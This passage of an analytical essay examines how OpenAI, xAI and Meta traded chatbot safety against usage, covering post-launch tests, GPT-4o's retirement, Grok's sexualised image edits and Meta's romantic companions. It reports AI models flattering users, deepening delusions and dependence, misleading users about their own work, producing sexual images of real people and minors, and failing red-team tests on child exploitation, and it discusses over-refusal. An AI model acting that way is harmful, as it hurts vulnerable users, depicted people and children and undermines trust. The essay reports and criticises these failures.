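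GPT-5.1 is the closest of these cases to April 2025, because OpenAI was again releasing a more conversational model. The offline test and the preliminary A/B measurement both pointed to worse performance on emotional reliance, and OpenAI launched the model anyway, promising to investigate further. OpenAI had previously said it would block a launch on this kind of evidence, even if it came from a proxy measurement. The launch didn't clearly break that commitment, which never required a perfect score, but without a published limit, outsiders can't tell how close GPT-5.1 came to being stopped.

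For the three releases in 2026, OpenAI cited live experiments as reassurance after an offline score had fallen. In these experiments it counted unacceptable answers, rather than happy users as it had when it decided to launch HH. A live experiment can also show that an artificial test exaggerates a problem that is rare in practice.

This is still weak reassurance, because OpenAI reports only that it observed no increase. In the GPT-5.1 document, it said these measurements have wide error bars because unacceptable answers are rare and the A/B tests are relatively small. Suppose an automated grader checks 100,000 answers from each version, and the new version raises the expected number of unacceptable answers about self-harm from 20 to 30. The difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so OpenAI would miss this 50% rise around seven times in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, OpenAI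 would need to grade about 390,000 answers from each version, and it hasn't published how many it grades.

The offline tests can be small too. OpenAI reports that the decline in GPT-5.5's score for emotional reliance was not statistically significant, even though the share of bad answers rose more than sevenfold. A gap that large could be due to chance only if the test contained at most a couple of hundred independent answers per model, or a larger number that were closely related because they came from the same conversations. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol even though the decline in its self-harm score was statistically significant. The model still scored better than the May 2026 version of GPT-5.5 Instant, so the decline undid only part of a recent improvement. In its March, May and August documents, OpenAI says it will investigate why its offline and live results differ, which suggests that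 it hadn't settled the question by August.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes a newer method that may help, in which the company simulates a launch. OpenAI takes past conversations from users who allow such use, has the new model rewrite the last answer, and uses software to grade the result. It can do this with a very large number of conversations before any user sees the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast 40% more disallowed sexual content than for GPT-5.5, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and about 40% fewer unacceptable answers on mental health, from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the forecast with that model's real record, the forecast was typically off by a factor of 1.2.

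The simulation is a substantial improvement on the tests of April 2025, and it doesn't expose anyone to the new model. But the new model writes only the last answer, so the simulation can't show how that model's manner would have changed the conversation earlier. If a model would draw someone into a delusion over 200 messages, the simulation shows only what it would write after 199 messages from a conversation with another model.

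There is less evidence about personality. On 16 March 2026, less than two weeks after releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI updated it to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". Such lines invite another message, and Model Behavior had criticised HH for being too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI corrected the fault quickly, but only after releasing the model. There is better evidence that dishonesty can now stop a release, since OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because it misled users about its own work. The blocking alignment tests that OpenAI introduced for GPT-6 Astra followed a security incident and concern what an agent does with its access, so they provide little evidence about flattery.

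OpenAI kept its promise about known limitations for a while. In June 2025 it listed them for an update to ChatGPT's voice mode, including stray sounds that resembled advertisements. But its release notes for the style updates to the default model in January, February, March and May 2026 list none. According to the same notes, OpenAI shortened how long GPT-5.2 Thinking works on a problem at its lighter settings on 10 January 2026, and by mistake shortened the "Extended" setting too. It restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later. An accidental change that makes answers faster and slightly worse provokes much less outcry than one that makes the model praise bad ideas.

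### Removing GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The new model validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts that they protested and that Altman announced within days that paying users could keep GPT-4o. He added that OpenAI would watch how many people used it when deciding how long to offer it.

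Neither account of April mentions anyone asking for HH back. People had used that version for a few days, whereas GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and some had built habits and relationships around it. The longer a company waits, the more attached users become and the harder the model is to withdraw. But evidence of serious harm also takes months to collect, as it did in 2025, so a company is likely to have its best reasons for withdrawing a model at about the time its users will resist most.

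A company that removes a friendly chatbot model overnight may also hurt some of the people it means to protect. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve as they would for a friend. She also thought that socially isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. These are good reasons to withdraw such a model gradually and with support, but not to keep it indefinitely.

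OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It restored the model only to paying users, which makes sense as a response to customers who might cancel but not as a safety measure, because paying does not make someone less prone to delusions or dependence. In October 2025 psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, and Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems.

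OpenAI said in October that it was sending sensitive parts of conversations to safer models, even when the user had started with another one. This amounts to a partial withdrawal, because subscribers could still use GPT-4o for ordinary talk while a different model answered in a crisis. The arrangement depends on software recognising the crisis, so it does little about dependence that builds up slowly.

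OpenAI says feedback from the protest also "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 Instant was more conversational, and its scores on emotional reliance and mental health fell. OpenAI doesn't connect the two facts, and scores can fall for many reasons, but training a model to be warmer could plausibly also make people rely on it more. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 improved on emotional reliance. Its published scores support this for the slower Thinking model, whose share of unacceptable answers fell from 21.5% to 4.5%. For the Instant model, that share rose slightly, from 5.5% to 6.2%, although its mental-health failures almost disappeared.

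OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its main justification was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that the newer models now offered the warmth and customisation people had asked for. It did not mention sycophancy or any other safety concern.

Quiroz-Gutierrez converts the 0.1% into about 100,000 people, assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. That total is too low to fit the 800 million weekly users whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries report for late 2025. Every weekly user is active on at least one day in seven, so the average day must have at least

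800 million ÷ 7 ≈ 114 million users

even if nobody used ChatGPT twice in a week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that GPT-4o had hundreds of millions of users a day as early as the spring of 2025. If the true daily total was 200 million, then 0.1% is 200,000 people. At three active days a week, the figure assumed earlier, it is about 343,000. And if OpenAI calculated the share from weekly users, which its wording doesn't rule out, it is 800,000. The number of people who still chose GPT-4o each day was therefore probably between two and eight times the press estimate.

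Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of how much people wanted the model. OpenAI had limited GPT-4o to subscribers, so most of the users in the denominator could not choose it. If, hypothetically, one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. A company that plans to retire a model when usage is low can therefore hasten its retirement by restricting access. Someone who opened GPT-4o once for a poem also counts the same as someone who talked to it all evening, and after six months behind a paywall, heavy users were probably overrepresented.

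The 15 days' notice was shorter than the 30 days OpenAI gave for GPT-4.5 and the 90 it gave for o3 in May 2026, even though neither model had a following like GPT-4o's. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI. The company also left GPT-4o available for the time being through its API, the service that lets outside developers build on its models. Some users were already using the API to build their own versions of the companion they were about to lose. These versions need not include ChatGPT's break reminders, alerts to parents or rerouting of conversations in a crisis.

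## Loosened limits at xAI and Meta

It is still unclear how plainly anyone at OpenAI had identified GPT-4o's flattery before the launch of April 2025. At two other companies, staff named a specific danger well in advance. Safety teams at X, the social network that belongs to Elon Musk's xAI, warned that its AI tools could make sexual images of children and celebrities. Safety staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, objected to chatbots that would act out romances involving minors. Both companies released the products. Four questions help to judge whether a company in this position gave up safety for growth:

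1. Was there a mitigation, either in use or ready to adopt?
2. Did someone weaken or refuse it?
3. Did the people who decided know of the warnings?
4. Does the record tie their choice to usage or revenue?

Executives also loosen limits for reasons unrelated to growth. Refusals annoy people with harmless requests, safeguards take time to build, and some executives believe adults should be free to discuss what they like. A rise in usage after a company weakens a safeguard is therefore not enough to answer the last question.

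Most of the information about xAI comes from former employees and leaked material. The information about Meta comes mainly from internal messages that the state of New Mexico obtained for a lawsuit.

| Question | xAI: sexual material and image editing | Meta: companion chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was there a mitigation? | Yes: a rule that kept sexual material out of training (former employees) and obstacles to using real photos (an advocacy group) | Staff proposed parental controls and tighter limits on romance (internal messages) |
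| Did someone weaken or refuse it? | Yes: xAI changed the training rule by summer 2025 (insiders) and opened image editing to all X users in December (public fact) | Yes: leaders refused parental controls (one employee's message) |
| Did the decision-makers know? | X's management did (two insiders); no published document shows what Musk knew | Zuckerberg knew what staff had proposed (a meeting summary) |
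| Is there a link to usage or revenue? | Yes for the companions (leaked instructions); for image editing, insiders' accounts and two states' allegations | No usage or revenue figure; the meeting summary mentions free choice |

### How xAI changed its rules

The Washington Post interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymously, and obtained internal documents. Three people said xAI originally advised several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material in their reviews, to avoid teaching Grok to produce it. Two said this had changed by summer 2025. One person who worked on the image generator was allowed to label AI-made nudes. The same person had often seen requests to "undress" someone since that spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

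That is one person's estimate, but if it is even roughly right, xAI could have found the problem in an afternoon, without a large experiment. A tester who made ten such requests could have expected about nine to succeed. The worst effects of GPT-4o, by contrast, were so rare that an A/B test on a million people might have missed them.

The change in rules overlapped with a push for more usage. After Musk left his government post in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices and repeatedly pressed in meetings for more "user active seconds", his preferred measure of time spent with Grok. The timing is slight evidence against this push having caused the change, because xAI had sent its human data team, which helps to shape Grok's answers, a waiver in which staff agreed to work with sexual content some weeks before he left government. But Musk had been a visible presence at the company since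 early spring, so he may have been behind both the push and the change in rules.

The evidence is better for xAI's companions, chatbot characters designed for personal and often flirtatious conversation. The Post obtained and verified source code containing their instructions. xAI told one character, Ani, to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" from users and to be extremely jealous. It told another to "toss in a fun question or a random story" whenever a conversation stalled. These instructions show, without relying on anybody's memory, that xAI used jealousy and sexual interest to keep people talking. They don't cover the image editor, a separate product, for which the link to usage rests on former employees' accounts of the company's general direction.

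### The warnings before December

According to two people, X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, about the risk of illegal sexual images. X typically found child abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known images, which wouldn't include a picture that Grok had just altered. Some of the safety staff also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact, although xAI owned X.

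xAI's own AI safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. Its job was to prevent major harms such as the building of cyberweapons, so even these few people may have had little time for image abuse. A small group of senior leaders shared responsibility for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. Three of them announced their departures in early December, the month in which X got the image editor.

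xAI had public warnings too. In June 2025, an X post about Grok altering photos of real women drew more than 27 million views. In August, fifteen groups asked law enforcers to investigate Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for making images and videos. Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) says the tool was then part of a standalone app, with some "friction" for using real photos. If that description is accurate, the December release removed a mitigation and enlarged the audience at the same time.

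A former engineer, Devin Kim, has since sued xAI, alleging that he repeatedly warned about Grok before he left in September 2025. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* lists discrimination and information about weapons of mass destruction among the risks he says he raised. No court has tested his claims. If they are true, they are better evidence of xAI's general attitude to safety than of whether it foresaw the misuse of its image editor.

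### Usage and harm in the same eleven days

In December 2025 xAI built its editing tools into X, letting anyone with an account alter pictures. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the feature to 29 December. A user could tag Grok's account under a stranger's photo and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that requests rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Eleven months later, Oregon sued Musk's companies over the episode. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, gives figures from the state's complaint, including the number of reports the companies sent to the US clearing house for suspected child exploitation.

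| Signal | Measure | Figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usage | Images that Grok posted on X | 311,762 in nine days, then more than 4.4 million in the next nine | Conger and colleagues, from an analytics firm's data |
| Usage | Average daily downloads of the Grok app, worldwide | 72% higher on 1–19 January than on the same days of December | The Washington Post, from the research firm Sensor Tower |
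| Harm | Sexualised images on X | About 3 million in 11 days | Center for Countering Digital Hate, from a sample |
| Harm | Sexualised images that appeared to show children | About 23,000 in 11 days | The same sample |
| Harm | Reports of suspected child exploitation from X and xAI | 116,850 in December, 220,234 in January | Oregon's complaint, in Silverman |

The Center took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had produced and classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Only 101 images in the sample were sexualised pictures of children, so sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate of 3 million sexualised images depends far more on the definition than on sampling error. The Center counted images of anyone in underwear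 or swimwear, whether or not the person had consented. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to examine 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand and counted only images of women. They estimate that Grok produced at least 1.8 million such images in nine days, and they call that estimate conservative.

The rise in exploitation reports is harder to interpret because they cover all of X and their number also increases when a company searches more thoroughly. Oregon says xAI has filed more than 135,000 such reports since 2025, and investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 because the rest lacked necessary information.

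In earlier cases, a company had to weigh a gain among many users against harm to a few. Here a single request could register as a gain and also cause the harm. When someone asked Grok to undress a woman in a photo, telemetry would record an active user, more time spent and a completed task, and that user might well have given the result a thumbs-up. The woman couldn't rate the result because she hadn't made the request, so a company that judged the editor by its users' satisfaction would have left out the harm to her. She could still complain in public, as some women did.

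If 65% of the 4.4 million images were sexualised, about 1.5 million weren't, which is still almost five times the total for the previous nine days. A filter that blocked every sexualised edit might therefore have left X with a large increase in usage. The total would probably have been below 1.5 million, since some people who made harmless pictures may have come because of the uproar.

The downloads are weaker evidence about the editor, because people could use the editor on X without the Grok app. The controversy drew more attention to Grok, and the app remained less restricted than X after the first limits. When Musk celebrated Grok's place at the top of app-store rankings, he credited its "up-to-the-second information". Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said on 6 January that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images,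 and other news may account for part of that traffic.

A staged rollout would have exposed the harm quickly. If X had first given the editor to 1% of accounts, and their users had behaved like everyone else, the Center's estimates imply that they would have made about 2,700 sexualised images a day, including about 21 that appeared to show children. The real numbers would have been lower, because in the full release people were copying one another and Musk's posts attracted attention. Even a tenth as many would have been obvious to anyone who looked at a sample of the output.

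### The restrictions and Musk's replies

On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation on its network to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. A payment record can make an abusive user easier to trace. But as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, a paywall changes who can request an edit, and the tool still needs rules for which edits to allow. Critics accused X of simply charging for the abuse. Virginia, which sued on the same day as Oregon, says people could still produce abusive images after the change.

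On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. X also promised to block users from making such images "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and said xAI would do the same in the Grok app. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The Post found that people in the United States could still make the forbidden images in the app.

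X never withdrew the editor. It took ten days to impose its first limit, whereas OpenAI began replacing its flattering model three days after all users got it. The Center estimates that each of those ten days added an average of about 270,000 sexualised images. X also had less technical excuse for delay than OpenAI, since it could have gone back to how things were in early December by switching off one feature, without losing improvements elsewhere in the model.

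Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This doesn't contradict the Center's figure, which includes children in swimwear or sexual poses. He also said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of prompts may sometimes get an unexpected result, and that xAI then fixes the bug at once. He said that with adult settings on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in an R-rated film.

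A rule against illegal images protects people unevenly, because two women whose photos strangers have altered in the same way may suffer equally while only one lives in a country that forbids it. Users got many of these pictures without hacking Grok. They asked for them in public replies, and Grok posted them publicly.

The company repeated much of this defence after the two states sued on 23 November 2026. It said that people who tried to make explicit images of minors or of real people had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said that software now checks every prompt before Grok makes an image and every image afterwards. These checks are a real mitigation, but the defence doesn't explain why requests for revealing pictures of real women succeeded so easily in the first week of January.

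xAI has also pursued users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse material, the first such case, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. In a challenge to a state law against AI "nudification", the company said it had suspended more than 50,000 accounts and made over 70,000 reports, which led to 244 arrests, as News From The States reports. These measures may deter some people. They work after someone has made the image, whereas a refusal by the model prevents it.

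### What the states allege

Virginia alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users, and that Musk led the decision to compete on sexual content, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Dan Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general, says the companies treated the lack of safety measures as "a feature, not a bug". The companies' opponents in court made these claims, and no judge or jury has ruled on them.

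A filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI, supports the part of the allegation that xAI offered a more permissive mode on purpose. SpaceX had to disclose risks to investors before it listed its shares. The filing, as quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's Spicy mode as a risk*, describes Grok's "Spicy" image mode as one of several modes "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved" output. It doesn't show that xAI meant people to use its tools on photos of strangers.

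The filing also listed a reserve of more than $500 million for potential litigation losses, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). In April SpaceX had warned that it might lose access to some markets because of inquiries into the images, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). The harm did not become a financial risk until months after usage had grown.

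### Romantic chatbots at Meta

Meta released its AI companions in early 2024. New Mexico later obtained employees' emails and messages about them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. A court filing made some of these messages public in January 2026, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes them. Messages like these are good evidence of what staff thought at the time, but the state, which was trying to win its case, chose which ones to file.

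The staff worried that adults would create characters under 18 and have romances with them. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he didn't think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors". The staff also worried that real teenagers would have romantic or sexual conversations with the chatbots.

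Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, seems to have sided with the safety staff about underage characters. In a February message, an employee relayed his view that adults shouldn't be able to use these characters for romance, and said he wanted to block sexually "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers. It is unclear from the message what he thought about older teenagers, or about romantic talk that wasn't explicit.

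According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he thought that in other areas Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and should let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. The summary also says he believed the "narrative should be framed around" general principles of "choice and non-censorship".

In March, one employee wrote to another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", meaning the generative AI features, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". The exchange also mentions work on romance chatbots that people under 18 would be allowed to use.

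Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents that Reuters describes. In the March message, an employee reports what other managers said Zuckerberg had decided, and managers sometimes invoke the chief executive to end an argument. The messages are therefore fairly strong evidence that Meta refused the controls, but weaker evidence that Zuckerberg himself did. Reuters wrote in its headline that he blocked curbs, which is a firmer claim than these messages support.

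Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He added that even these documents showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from making underage characters for romance. Stone is right about both points, but his reply doesn't address the parental controls. Meta could settle the matter by publishing the rest of the discussion.

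In a separate statement to Engadget for *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, Meta said parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, and that in October 2025 it had announced tools to give them more control. Seeing that a child uses a chatbot is useful, but it gives parents much less control than the off switch that staff had requested 19 months before that announcement.

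### Tests after the launch

Reporters found the problem with Meta's chatbots before the company acted on it. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users of all ages. In August Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that called it "acceptable" to engage a child in conversations that were "romantic or sensual". Meta told Reuters that it had approved this wording in error. It told Engadget that the passages were hypotheticals, not policy, and that it had removed them.

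Between those two reports, Meta had run its own tests of the product. Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* describes results from a 6 June 2025 report shown at trial. In red teaming, the product failed 66.8% of tests on child sexual exploitation. It failed 63.6% of tests on sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% on suicide and self-harm.

Axios writes that the chatbots fail to protect minors nearly 70% of the time, but that rate comes from red teamers, who choose difficult prompts. The share of real conversations that go wrong could be far lower. Axios also doesn't give the number of tests. Still, the results show that the safeguards were easy to get past. If the product was equally weak at launch, a tester who made five independent attempts on child exploitation would have had a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one failure.

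Meta opened AI Studio, its tool for making personalised chatbots, to the broader public in July 2024, about 11 months before the test report. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness who had access to the documents, said that this kind of exercise "should definitely" come before a public release. The published results don't show whether Meta had run earlier tests, or what it would have done if one had gone badly. Meta had a bad result by June 2025 and left the characters available to teenagers for another seven months.

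In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. It did so the week before the internal messages became public and shortly before the trial. The court case may well have hurried the decision, although Meta had been working on the controls since at least October.

### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico filed its lawsuit in December 2023, before the companions came out. The case was mainly about Facebook and Instagram, and the chatbots became additional evidence. The state sued under laws against deceptive and unconscionable trade practices, accusing Meta of failing to disclose the dangers of child sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026).

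On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. AP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026) reports that jurors sided with prosecutors who argued that the company put profits above safety. They set civil penalties of $375 million, equivalent to 75,000 penalties at the $5,000 maximum. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on the maximum penalties for 207,800 teenage users, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

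The verdict is stronger evidence than an allegation, but it doesn't establish who refused the parental controls for chatbots, or why. The jury ruled on Meta's conduct across its platforms and could have reached the same conclusion if Meta had never made a companion chatbot.

In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered new safeguards, including restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. The limit, about three hours a day, directly caps time spent, a measure that companies usually try to raise. The order covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The judge did not restrict features such as infinite scroll because restricting them at Meta but not at its competitors would harm the company. A separate New Mexico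 penalty of $25 billion, reported in PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026), concerns Facebook users' privacy, not the companions.

### Usage or a belief in free choice

At xAI, more usage was an explicit goal, and the leaked instructions show that the company used sexual material to pursue it. Musk might have loosened the rules even if nobody had been measuring how long people used the product, since he described R-rated nudity as "the de facto standard in America". No published document records why xAI opened the image editor to every X account at once. Growth is the most likely reason, given what former employees say about the previous six months, but this is an inference.

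Meta's messages contain no return rate, forecast or revenue target. The closest is an email from Nick Clegg, then its head of global policy, who feared that sexual interactions might become teenagers' dominant use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for," he asked. If Clegg was right about demand, strict limits would have greatly reduced teenagers' use of the companions. But he raised this as an objection to the product, and the published documents don't show anyone using it to argue for looser limits.

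A belief in free choice therefore explains much better why Zuckerberg allowed adults racier conversations than why Meta refused parental controls, since an off switch would have given parents a choice they didn't have. Even for the adult policy, the meeting summary is ambiguous, because a "narrative" that Meta should "frame" around choice could be the reason for the policy or the way to present it in public. Meta may have refused the controls to protect usage among teenagers, to avoid delaying the launch, or because its leaders thought the other limits were enough. The published messages show that Meta refused, but not why.

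## OpenAI's tightening and loosening of ChatGPT

A company that restricts a chatbot after an incident soon hears from users who liked the old version, but rarely from people the new limits have protected, because they seldom know it. This happened to Microsoft in February 2023, after it had built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recall that the chatbot made threats in long conversations and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke odd answers. On 17 February it limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. On 21 February it raised the limits to 6 and 60, citing users who wanted longer chats back.

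The six-turn limit was cautious because it was still far below the length at which Microsoft had seen trouble. By June the company allowed 30 turns per session, so it was relying on changes to the chatbot itself to prevent trouble. But Microsoft could adjust its limit one turn at a time and observe the effects. OpenAI had a harder problem in 2025 because warmth and agreement, unlike turns, can't be counted.

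### The claim that OpenAI had mitigated the problem

Between August and October 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious. It replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, began searching conversations for signs of suicidal intent, and updated GPT-5 on 3 October to respond better to people in distress. Some users complained that the chatbot had become cold, and OpenAI had already restored GPT-4o for subscribers.

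In mid-October Altman announced on X that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases. He said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said the company had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools. ChatGPT would soon be able to behave more like GPT-4o for people who wanted that, and in December verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it.

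OpenAI published its main evidence on 27 October, about two weeks after the announcement. Besides the 65% cut in unsatisfactory answers described earlier, it reported that the updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the August version. It also estimated that the model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations. The October update did far better than the August version in the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests that OpenAI later published with GPT-5.1.

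Outside testers also found improvement, but they still saw problems. Nina Vasan, the Stanford psychiatrist who had praised GPT-5's advice, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it could not detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on heavy use found that the new model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises but still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

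Altman had good evidence if "mitigate" means "reduce", but it came from tests of what the model wrote. OpenAI published no count of people harmed before and after the update. It could hardly have had a meaningful one, because the update was less than two weeks old when he posted, and families and reporters had needed months to uncover the crises of that spring.

The evidence also came from the restrictive version. A company that shows a cautious model is safer has to test it again after making it less cautious. OpenAI did this in November for the more conversational GPT-5.1 Instant, which did worse on the two tests described earlier. It released the model anyway, giving up part of the improvement on which Altman had based his announcement.

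Altman's argument about the other users is still serious. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a colder default affects about 1,400 people without such signs for every person with them. Restricting only users flagged by software would spare most of the people without signs. But if that software were the hypothetical classifier used earlier, which wrongly flags 1% of unaffected users, OpenAI would still restrict about 16 unaffected people for each affected one.

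Those ratios depend on who counts as vulnerable. If they include the 5% to 15% of people who may be prone to delusional thinking, a cautious default affects only about 6 to 19 other people for each person it might protect. Most of the others lose some warmth or convenience, while a few vulnerable people may avoid a hospital admission, so even the larger ratio isn't enough to justify relaxing the default.

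Refusals can also hurt vulnerable people. Someone who mentions suicidal thoughts and gets only a refusal may take it as rejection and stop talking. A crude filter would also block a novelist who has a legitimate reason to ask about suicide. A company therefore has to measure unnecessary refusals along with dangerous answers. Otherwise, it could improve its safety score by refusing almost everything.

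OpenAI also responded by letting customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". (Microsoft had offered Bing users a choice of tone in 2023.) This works well for people who know what kind of conversation is good for them. But someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot's affection, or who believes it has confirmed a delusion, is likely to choose the setting that makes the problem worse.

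### Code Orange and code red

In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

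This is the most direct evidence that people at OpenAI saw safety and usage as in tension. According to the employees, the head of the product connected the safer version with a weak response from users. Nobody made that connection in the messages at Meta.

It still doesn't prove that the usage goal caused the relaxation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries date Altman's post to mid-October and Turley's message only to October, so the post may have come first. OpenAI had also been considering adult material since at least May 2024, when it wrote in its first Model Spec that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such material in age-appropriate settings. The usage goal may have affected when and how far OpenAI relaxed its limits, even if the company had other reasons to relax them.

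A model may also fail to "connect" for reasons other than protecting people too much. GPT-5 could have disappointed users because it was terse or misread what they wanted, and OpenAI could fix either fault without making the model more flattering. The accounts of Turley's message don't describe any analysis that distinguished between these explanations.

On 1 December Altman declared a "code red". Newsday, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he called in a memo for improvements in ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation. To make room for this, OpenAI would put off several other projects, among them advertising, a personal assistant named Pulse, and agents to help users with shopping and health. Google had released its Gemini 3 model the month before.

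Faster and more reliable answers pose little danger, and OpenAI delayed a possible source of revenue by postponing advertising. Personalisation is more ambiguous, because a chatbot that remembers personal details, from allergies to private fears, is more useful but may also be harder to leave. The memo's call for "better use of user signals" also suggested a return to the kind of feedback that had made GPT-4o flatter people.

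OpenAI was under commercial pressure. ChatGPT missed the company's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and losing subscribers remained a problem, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The weekly total doesn't show whether OpenAI met its separate goal for daily users, or how much of the shortfall came from a colder chatbot and how much from better rivals.

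### Adult mode

OpenAI employees had argued about erotic chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 Replika, an app for creating AI friends, was using OpenAI's language model. Sexual exchanges were common on the app, and many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings. Some OpenAI employees, including Gretchen Krueger, considered it risky to let Replika use the model. Others said adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was foreseen."

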